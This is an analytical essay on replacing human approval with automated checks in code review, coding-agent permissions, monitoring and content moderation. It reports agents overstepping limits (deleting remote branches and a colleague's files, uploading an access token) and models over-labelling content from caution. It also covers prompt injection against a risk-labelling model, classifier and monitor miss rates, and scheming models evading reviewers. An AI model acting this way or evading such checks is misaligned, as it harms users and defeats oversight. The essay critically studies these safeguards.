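### What Meta's results can show

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and landed about 331,000 of them. Meta's developers reverted (undid after landing) RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that layered automation can greatly reduce review bottlenecks "without compromising production safety".

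These ratios don't show whether review was unnecessary, because RADAR picks out low-risk changes. Suppose that 100,000 changes arrive, nobody reviews them, and 100 cause incidents. A good risk score might put only 2 of those 100 in the safer half and the other 98 in the riskier half. The safer half would then have about one-fiftieth the incident rate of the riskier half, even though neither was reviewed.

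In Meta's case, people were presumably reviewing most of the other changes, and those still caused incidents fifty times as often. Human review is unlikely to cause incidents, so the two groups were almost certainly very different to begin with. The ratio is good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes. To measure what review adds, Meta would have to compare similar low-risk changes with and without human review, ideally assigned at random.

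A smaller problem is that the ratios cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. People may have reviewed some of these, and authors may have abandoned others. If none of the 204,000 ever landed, the incident rate among the changes that did land would still be very low, but closer to a thirtieth than a fiftieth of the rate elsewhere.

A footnote in the paper is more relevant than either ratio. It reports that domain experts examined all the incidents and deemed that none "have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means that a reviewer would not have caught them, it is direct evidence that review would have added little. But company employees made this judgment in hindsight, and the paper does not give the number of incidents or explain how the experts reached their view.

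Meta also relaxed a threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not get worse, but they give revert and incident rates only for the rollout as a whole. They don't give separate rates for the newly admitted changes, which are the ones that matter for deciding where to set the threshold. They do acknowledge that the assignment was not random and that developers may fix a fault without anyone recording an incident.

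The time savings are plausible, but the paper misstates them. It reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", and no time can fall by more than 100%. The figure presumably means that changes with human review took several times as long as those without it.

### Vercel's trial

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has at least attempted the comparison that Meta lacks. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week, all of which used to need human approval. The average wait was 29 hours. More than half of the approvals came without comments, and 18% came within five minutes.

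Vercel had a language model label each pull request high or low risk. A person still has to approve high-risk changes, which include those to authentication, payments and security. Low-risk changes, such as styling and documentation, get automatic approval. Fixed rules override the model, so a pull request that touches 100 or more files is always high-risk, and changes to certain protected paths always need a person's approval. The company first generated the labels silently, then showed them to engineers, and only then used them to control approvals. It also committed in advance to stopping if the revert rate tripled from its usual 1.7%.

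Vercel reverted none of 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review, and 2 (0.39%) of 513 low-risk ones that a person reviewed. It concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

This is a much better comparison than Meta's because both groups had the same label. The selection effect is also visible, since reviewed low-risk changes had less than a quarter of the repository's usual revert rate. But there were only two reverts among the 1,184 pull requests, and if review had no effect, both would land in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that review does harm, and zero reverts out of 671 is still compatible with a true revert rate of up to about 0.6%.

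Vercel also did not assign the reviews at random. It reports that 43% of low-risk pull requests got voluntary reviews, and 513 is 43% of 1,184, so the reviewed group seems to be the changes that someone chose to have reviewed. Engineers are more likely to ask for a review when they feel unsure about a change, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier to start with, and the reviews may have prevented reverts that the comparison cannot show. Some teams may instead simply like reviews, as Vercel suggests. About 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, so the trial may largely have compared no review with a very light one.

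Reverts are a rough measure of harm. Developers often fix a bug with a second change instead of reverting the first. A security hole leads to a revert only if somebody finds it, and code that is just hard to maintain is almost never reverted. Developers also revert some changes as a precaution, when there is no bug.

Only one change in the trial was rolled back because of an incident. The model had labelled the change, which affected how the site redirects visitors, as high-risk, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it. Triage worked in this case, but the final human check failed. One case can't establish how often that happens, but it does count against the assumption that human review is the safe part of such a system.

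Vercel's summary is that "Mandatory review was already theater". The quick approvals support this, but the lack of comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because when few changes are bad, even an excellent reviewer will have nothing to say about most of them. The changes in the remaining reviews are a better argument for Vercel's arrangement. Reviewers went from 13 pull requests a week to about 5, got to large high-risk ones in 9 hours, down from almost 25, and raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. These are before-and-after figures, so other things may have changed, but they are what a defender of the tiered rule would predict.

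The model labels 92% of security changes high-risk, so the other 8% can skip review unless another rule catches them. It labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk, but a failed or invalid answer sends the change to a person. The model also reads text that the change's author controls, so an attacker could use it to try to influence the label. Vercel strips out invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It describes the worst outcome of a successful attack as the approval of one low-risk pull request, but this understates the risk because the attacker would aim to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk.

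### How often people review AI-written changes

Meta and Vercel chose which changes could go without human review, but many projects seem to have ended up with a similar arrangement without planning it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub repositories. They found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only by AI agents, so 84% had no visible human review.

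The same study gives a reason not to blame this on careless treatment of AI-written code. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 69.9% of the agents' changes and 69.2% of the people's had no visible human review. That share varied much more between repositories than between agents and people. The kind of attention did depend on who wrote the code. Orders to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, made up 26% of human comments on the agents' changes and less than 2% of those on changes that people had written.

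The 84% is an upper limit on the share of pull requests that go unread, because Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed even if a maintainer read it carefully and merged it without commenting. The study also counts pull requests, not merges, so it doesn't follow that 84% of the AI-written code in these projects was merged unread.

Developers report being stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a change written by a person. But the paper also cites an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it, while more complex code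 led them to accept more faulty revisions. Designers should rely on developers' behaviour where it differs from their survey answers.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same survey, may explain part of the gap. Respondents said that whether they would spend time on an AI-written change depended on whether it had a limited scope, evidence beyond passing tests, and a person who would answer for it after the merge. Reviewers who apply that standard will reject or postpone many AI-written changes without reading them. This is also a form of triage, and it is safe as long as nobody merges the changes they set aside.

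### When AI reviews AI

The use of AI systems to review code written by other AI systems has grown very quickly. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of such cases rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 by the third.

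In most cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the pull request. This was true of 208,145 of the pull requests, and Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot-written ones that had an AI review. Using a different product would not guarantee a different model, since several products can run on the same one.

The study found no sign in the number of comments that reviewers were more lenient with their own product's changes. Three of the four reviewers it compared wrote 58% to 65% more comments on average on those changes than on others. A small number of heavily criticised pull requests account for most of the difference, and the changes themselves may have differed. A reviewer can also write many comments and still miss an important bug. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no record of which changes were faulty, so they could not measure shared blind spots. They propose planting known defects to do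 so. They also could not see whether a person had reviewed the same changes.

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied a set of AI-written pull requests on which reviewers had only commented. When all the reviewers were AI agents, 45.2% of the pull requests were merged, compared with 68.4% when all were people. The shares closed without a merge were 34.9% and 21.6%, respectively. The paper concludes that AI reviewers should support people and not replace them.

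That may be right, but the merge rates don't show it. A maintainer who wants a change will usually turn up to discuss it, so a pull request that attracts only bots may be one that nobody wanted. A low merge rate could even be a good sign, if the reviewers were stopping bad code. Chowdhury and Ferdous also argue that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. Their evidence is that in 60% of the abandoned cases, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious issue. But they did not measure the noise in merged pull requests, where it might have been just as high.

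In the study's data, pull requests with only AI reviewers received comments but never an approval or a formal request for changes, so a person or a merge setting must have decided whether to merge them. All these studies used data from before Copilot could approve anything, so nobody yet has comparable evidence on what happens when an AI approval counts.

### Can an AI be the second person?

Many organisations require two people to agree to a change because an auditor, a customer or a security standard calls for it. GitHub will count Copilot's approval towards its own rule, but the standards have their own definitions of approval.

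The clearest example is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for rating how well a project protects its code against tampering. At Level 4, the highest level in SLSA's *Source* requirements, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is "a human who is authorized by the organization", so an AI approval cannot count as one of the two. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent uploads the change under its own identity, the plain reading is that two people have to review it.

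An earlier draft, SLSA's *source requirements*, seems to have had a looser rule. It defined a trusted robot as automation that could "propose and/or approve changes". The current definition drops those words, but an organisation may still make an exception and let a trusted robot merge changes that two people have not reviewed. The examples are Dependabot, which updates software libraries, and bots that copy code between repositories. A team could try to bring an AI reviewer under this exception, but SLSA also requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. A reviewer that takes instructions from the author's own branch fits badly with the purpose of that condition.

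PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, leaves more room for AI review. Version 4.0.1, as reproduced on the website WithPCI, allows code review by "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". If a company reviews code manually, someone other than the author must do it, and management must approve the result before release. These conditions apply only to manual reviews. An AI review could therefore count as the code review, but the standard's separate change control requirements would still determine who has to authorise the release.

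SOC 2, an audit that many software companies undergo to reassure customers, is looser still. Vercel argues that such frameworks require a well-defined process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving changes, but do not specifically require one person to read another's code. It adds that its new system leaves a better record, since 52% of the old approvals had no documentation. Vercel says it stayed compliant throughout, but it does not describe an auditor's findings on the new system. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a thread on the compliance company Vanta's forum, a practitioner asks whether anyone has got AI-only approvals through an audit. A team that is unsure should agree the wording of its approval rule with the auditor before it turns the feature on.

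These differences reflect the question of what the second person is for. If the purpose is to find bugs, a good model may well do better than a tired colleague. But two-person rules also exist to stop a dishonest employee, or an attacker using an employee's account, from putting something harmful into the product. P-SSCRM's *P.4.1 Security code review*, part of a framework for managing software supply-chain risk, calls manual review by another programmer "essential" for finding vulnerabilities that someone planted on purpose, and automated tools merely "beneficial". It gives no measurements to support this, and people certainly miss planted faults. The stronger reason for human review is that an author can keep sending a model new versions until it approves one, and may be able to edit the model's instructions. A colleague would probably question repeated submissions of the same change.

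A team can let Copilot approve changes and still require a human reviewer by raising GitHub's required number of approvals from one to two. But if Copilot declines to approve a change, two colleagues must approve it instead. Claude Approvals avoids this by letting the policy set how many human approvals a path needs separately from where the model may approve. Teams that promise customers two-person review should count people rather than approvals, because a rule that counts only approvals can now be met with the author as the only human involved.

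## Approving the actions of AI agents

Code reviewers judge a change before it reaches the product, but coding agents also act while they are still working on the change. They install software, delete files, send data over the network and run commands on live systems. Some of these actions take effect within a second and cannot be undone, so a review at the merge comes too late. Each action therefore has to be approved or blocked before it runs, which may require hundreds of decisions in an afternoon.

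Most mishaps that developers describe involve no malice. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call it *overeagerness* when a model trying to achieve the user's goals takes surprising and sometimes reckless actions that go beyond what a reasonable user would expect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

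### Why constant prompts fail

One safeguard is to ask the user to approve each risky action, which Claude Code used to do by default. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and in August that they approved 97%. It interprets the high rates as a sign that people approve requests without reading them.

High approval rates alone are weak evidence that reviewers have stopped paying attention, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and nobody takes this as a sign of inattention. The test with 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a plainly dangerous command, is much better evidence.

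People also respond to approval prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and many of these rules covered almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Without an automatic check, then, many users would probably have no check at all.

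### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *auto mode* replaces the prompts with rules and a model-based classifier that decide whether each action may run. Four parts of the system can accept an action.

| What accepts the action | Which actions it covers | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of safe tools and the user's own narrow rules | Reading and searching files, planning, and anything the user has allowed | By rule |
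| The project boundary | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | By rule |
| Stage one of the classifier | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file operations elsewhere | A model answers yes or no without reasoning |
| Stage two of the classifier | Actions that stage one flagged | The model reasons before it answers |

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any of the user's rules that it recognises as broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. Otherwise, the commands most able to cause damage would bypass the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

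Edits inside the project pass without a check because the user can review them later through version control. Skipping the check is a reasonable way to save effort if somebody does review them. In the GitHub projects that Duma and colleagues studied, most agent-written pull requests had no visible human review, so a team that relies on later review should find out whether its own people read the edits.

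Anthropic calls stage one a filter, but it also makes the final acceptance decision for every action it does not flag, because those actions run with no other check first. Anthropic instructs stage one to err on the side of blocking, which suits this role. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer the other way, to comment only when the comment was likely to be worth reading.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, which might contain hostile instructions. This makes the classifier fairly independent of the agent. Its two stages are much less independent of each other, because they use the same model and the same prompt apart from the final instruction. If the model misunderstands what the user wanted in the first stage, it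 may well make the same mistake in the second.

When the classifier blocks an action, the action does not run. The agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person, or the process stops if no person is available. Anything the classifier blocks therefore has a safe default outcome.

### What the second stage releases

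Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions.

| | False-alarm rate on ordinary actions | Miss rate on overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Stage one caught 93.4% of the overeager actions and missed 6.6%. The full pipeline caught 83%, so stage two wrongly cleared about 11% of the actions that stage one had caught (10.4 of every 93.4). These are the two kinds of miss in the earlier miss-rate formula.

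In return, stage two removed about 95% of the false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions stage two would prevent about 810 wrong blocks and release one dangerous action. The pipeline would hardly be usable without stage two, because a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions instead of about 5,000.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

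The sample is very small. A miss rate of 17% is about 9 actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%, and the estimate that stage two releases 11% rests on five or six actions. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the ones a classifier is most likely to miss.

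Anthropic has since changed the classifier. It added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, and gave the classifier more information about where code is going and what a command would discard. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The 17% was measured on the old classifier, but the newer figures come from different kinds of items and can't simply replace it.

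Auto mode began in March as an optional research preview, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. If the settings file in someone else's project sets auto mode as the default, Claude Code ignores that setting, but it also ignores the user's own default and starts in the built-in mode, which is now auto mode.

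In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. It offered the mode to the first group, but a default applies to both groups, including careful users who never chose a setting because the old default suited them.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox but must ask before doing anything outside it. With *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of a person. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

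*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The automatic reviewer received the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

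The sandbox accepts about 93% of the actions, and the reviewer accepts nearly all the rest. A sandbox's clear advantage over a classifier is that it applies a fixed limit without interpreting anyone's intentions. But it doesn't check whether an action within that limit is a good idea, so an agent can still destroy hours of unsaved work without leaving the sandbox.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. This miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real incidents, and neither figure covers actions that never reach the reviewer. As a rough estimate, if all 7 denials were correct and the reviewer also missed 9.7% of dangerous requests in real use, it would approve about 0.75 dangerous actions in every 10,000, or 75 in a million.

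Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and that testers had misled it into approving commands. They also say it does not protect against *scheming*, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. The reviewer judges a request by how it appears when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, and a model that hides its aims may make requests that look ordinary.

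Users have limited authority to override the reviewer model. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but OpenAI sends the retry through the reviewer again, and the reviewer may refuse it if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. The action then remains blocked unless the user changes the settings.

### What the user has authorised

Anthropic's account of the classifier's misses suggests that its main difficulty is working out what the user has agreed to. An independent test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, supports this. They gave deliberately vague requests to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but does not say whose files. The answer key allows the agent to delete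 only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent was allowed to change, and sent the same actions to the same checkers again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, vague request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, vague request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
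|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the requests were vague, an approval was almost no evidence that the action was authorised, because the checkers blocked authorised and out-of-scope actions at rates that did not differ significantly. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

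Anthropic instructs its own classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, approving the deletion of a colleague's files is a mistake, though one could argue that the checkers did nothing wrong, since nobody had told them the rule. However, a checker that blocked every doubtful action would also block a great deal of legitimate work.

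Switching to a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the scope helped the agents as well as the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A team may gain more from writing down what its agents may touch than from buying a better checker. The gain will be smaller in practice, because the added sentences came from the answer key and real users will forget things. The Claude Code sample was also small, at 24 out-of-scope actions.

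When the scope was clear, showing the tools' output to a set of test models cut their misses from 9% to 2%, because a command to cancel job 4172 does not show whose job it is. The extra information did not help with vague requests. Anthropic's decision to hide tool output protects the classifier from hostile text but can lead to more misses. Codex sometimes classified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the likely damage was limited. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether lack of authorisation alone is enough to block an action.

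Even when a request is clear, it can be hard to know what a command will do. The same command to rebuild a project can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on the scripts it calls. To address this, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker called Caper, which first runs the command in a disconnected copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep them or roll them back.

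On tasks where the command's text concealed its effect, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of tasks, the share fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Wu and colleagues ran both Caper and the classifier with the same OpenAI model, so these figures compare the two designs and do not measure the classifier that Anthropic ships. The report of effects also reduced false alarms. In a separate comparison, a model blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks when it read only the conversation and 1.0% when it also had the report.

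This check cost about 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents when the same model read the text without the report, and the sandbox added about half a second per approved command. These small increases weaken the argument that checking every command accurately would take too many resources. But the check works only where the effects stay inside the copy, because nobody can roll back an email or a payment. A program may also behave differently the second time it runs.

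### The case for replacing the human approver

Both companies compare their checkers with what users do, rather than with what an attentive user could do. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests make people less safe, because users turn the sandbox off, write rules that are too broad or approve commands they don't understand. They also want to separate doing the task from reviewing the actions it involves. The main agent is trained to finish the task, so it tends to treat a boundary as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

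Anthropic also reports evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This gap may overstate how much safer auto mode is, because the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which were seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the systems more to flag. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

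The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that auto mode is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in material that it reads, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

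Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with no permission checks, so the test can show very little about what auto mode adds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had more room for improvement, and Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

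Another objection concerns responsibility. In InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode*, Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, observes that the AI "is now the approver, not just the actor", while most governance documents still name a person as the approver. An organisation in that position has given the AI acceptance authority without deciding to, and may not know who should answer for a bad approval.

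Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though it found that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. This advice assigns the most serious decisions to the weaker checker. It makes sense if a person who sees two important requests a day examines them more closely than one who sees two hundred trivial ones. Users are more willing to reject plans than single commands, which suggests that this may be true, but nobody seems to have measured how many dangerous production changes a reviewer catches when requests are few and important.

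Following the advice also requires a way to identify high-stakes changes. If the classifier does this, any high-stakes change it misjudges never reaches the person. A fixed rule is safer. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help scientists run large computations, lets agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Submitting a computation always requires the user's approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. A software team could treat deployment to production the same way, and withhold the production passwords from the agent until somebody has approved the deployment.

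### Monitoring after the action

Unlike Auto mode and Auto-review, *asynchronous monitoring* cannot stop an action, because it examines the record of what an agent has already done. Typically a model reads the transcripts and flags the suspicious ones for people to investigate. Research on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they may be working against their users, uses the same division of labor. A trusted model that is cheap to run ranks items for people, who have limited capacity to audit them.

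The two kinds of check protect against different losses. If an agent changes a setting and a monitor raises the alarm ten minutes later, the team can change it back and loses only ten minutes. If the agent publishes a secret key, the team can replace the key after the alarm but cannot undo the disclosure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, accordingly discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and lists monitoring apart from blocking measures such as sandboxes and classifiers.

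Monitoring can find problems that a check on single actions would miss, because a series of harmless steps may add up to something the user never wanted. It also supplies examples for testing the blocking check. Lim and Neo note that Anthropic and OpenAI found real cases of overeagerness by monitoring their internal traffic, which outside researchers cannot see.

The monitor's miss rate matters as much as a classifier's because people read almost none of the transcripts the monitor doesn't flag. If agents produce 50,000 transcripts a day and staff can read 100, the monitor determines which 100 they read. Any harmful action in the other 49,900 has already taken effect, and nobody will review it.

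monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. They want independent evaluators to test whether the monitors cover every place where agents run, whether they would detect an agent acting without permission, and whether the monitoring models are themselves trustworthy.

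Anthropic's case for safety rests only partly on monitoring. In the part of its risk report on misalignment, Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and only later that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated. An appendix describes the monitoring and its important limitations. Anthropic also acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, in which case more would depend on the monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment of this part of the report, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

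The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR has also tested monitoring systems directly. Its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's in the spring of 2026 and, with a researcher from Redwood Research, three weeks testing OpenAI's in the autumn. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

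Monitors may also become less accurate even if nobody changes them. Many read an agent's written reasoning about its next step as well as its actions, so they depend on that reasoning being informative. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A miss rate measured on one model's transcripts may therefore underestimate the miss rate on its successor's, so a team that upgrades its agents has to measure it again.

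## Deciding removals and appeals in content moderation

On a social network, a post usually goes live as soon as its author publishes it. Software may check it at upload, but most posts never reach a human moderator. Moderation also differs from code review in that a rejection can do serious harm by itself. If a platform deletes a shop's page by mistake, the owner may lose a week's income before anyone reviews the case. A platform therefore has to decide separately who may accept posts and who may accept removals.

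### Leaving up and taking down

Posts normally stay up by default, while removing a post or closing an account needs a verdict from a model, a rule or a person. If people review only the removals a model proposes, the model still accepts nearly all posts.

The two mistakes hurt different people: a scam that stays up hurts readers, and a wrongful removal hurts the author.

Suppose a human review costs 50 cents and is always right. Wrongly removing an ordinary post does $5 of harm, wrongly closing an account does $500, and leaving up a scam does $200. Under the break-even rule, a model may remove a post without human review only if the chance that the post is harmless is below 10%. It may close an account without review only if the chance that the owner is innocent is below 0.1%, and it may leave a post up without review only if the chance that the post is a scam is below 0.25%. A model could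 easily be good enough to remove posts but not to close accounts.

The need for speed can also justify treating the decisions differently. A platform may want a model to take down an apparent threat of violence immediately and have a person review it afterwards, since losing a harmless post for an hour does little damage. A mistaken account closure is harder to put right if the owner has already missed orders or lost contact with customers.

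The choice of model can make a platform more likely to miss abuse or to remove acceptable messages. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which some older models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few messages as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled too many. The researchers attributed the over-labelling to safety training that encourages caution. Such caution makes it safer to rely on a model when it decides to leave a message up, but riskier when it decides to remove one.

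### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose Marta receives a text from a fake bank and posts a screenshot of it with the words "This is a scam, don't click the link."

1. **Detection.** The platform compares the screenshot with known banned images and finds no match. A small, fast classifier then reads the post and finds it suspicious. Kath and colleagues explain that a large language model is often too slow and expensive to read every post, so platforms tend to save it for cases that confuse the smaller models.
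2. **Scoring.** The large model reads Marta's post, recognises the fraudulent link and puts the chance of a violation at 96%.
3. **Action.** This platform leaves up anything below 5%, removes anything above 95% and puts the rest in a queue for people. Marta's post disappears without a person seeing it. At 94%, it would have gone to a reviewer, who would probably have noticed the warning.
4. **Notice.** The platform tells Marta which rule it thinks she broke and that software made the decision.
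5. **Appeal.** Marta complains, and a reviewer opens the case. Kath and colleagues describe language models that summarise the evidence for reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. If the summary mentions the link but not Marta's warning, the reviewer may well repeat the model's mistake, much as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators tended to adopt GPT-4's labels.
6. **Outside dispute.** If Marta loses, she can take the case to an independent dispute body in the EU.

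Meanwhile, the scammer posts an advertisement for the same fake bank, with clean wording and a new web address. The advertisement scores 3% and stays up. The platform sends no notice because it has taken no action. Unless a reader reports the advertisement, nobody has a decision to appeal.

### Meta's plan for AI-first enforcement

In March 2026, Meta announced a plan to give AI more of these decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new systems use large language models and that Meta would cut back on outside moderation vendors. Meta had long paid moderators from companies such as Accenture.

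In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it will phase in "AI-first enforcement" only where a model has consistently beaten existing systems in all its tests. It compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. The new systems detect violations and can enforce the rules in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older systems covered about 80 languages.

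Meta reports three early results. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no existing review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and reduced mistakes by over 60%. A third system cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%.

These results are promising, but Meta gives no miss rates. Finding twice as much solicitation could mean going from 45% of it to 90%, or from 5% to 10%. The number of scams stopped is also hard to interpret without the number that got through. The drop in impersonation reports is more informative because users file those reports, though they can report only the impersonators they recognise.

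People will still write the policies, evaluate the models and make what Meta calls the most complex, high-impact decisions. Its examples are final decisions on appeals against account disablement and decisions to inform law enforcement when the law requires it. This wording still allows a model to make the initial decision to disable an account.

Having a person decide the final appeal makes sense because the stakes are high, there are fewer cases than at the first stage, and the account owner can supply information the model lacked. But this protects only people whose accounts Meta has closed. It doesn't catch scam accounts that a model wrongly leaves open, because the scammers won't appeal.

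By June, language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Informants said the main aim was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denied this.

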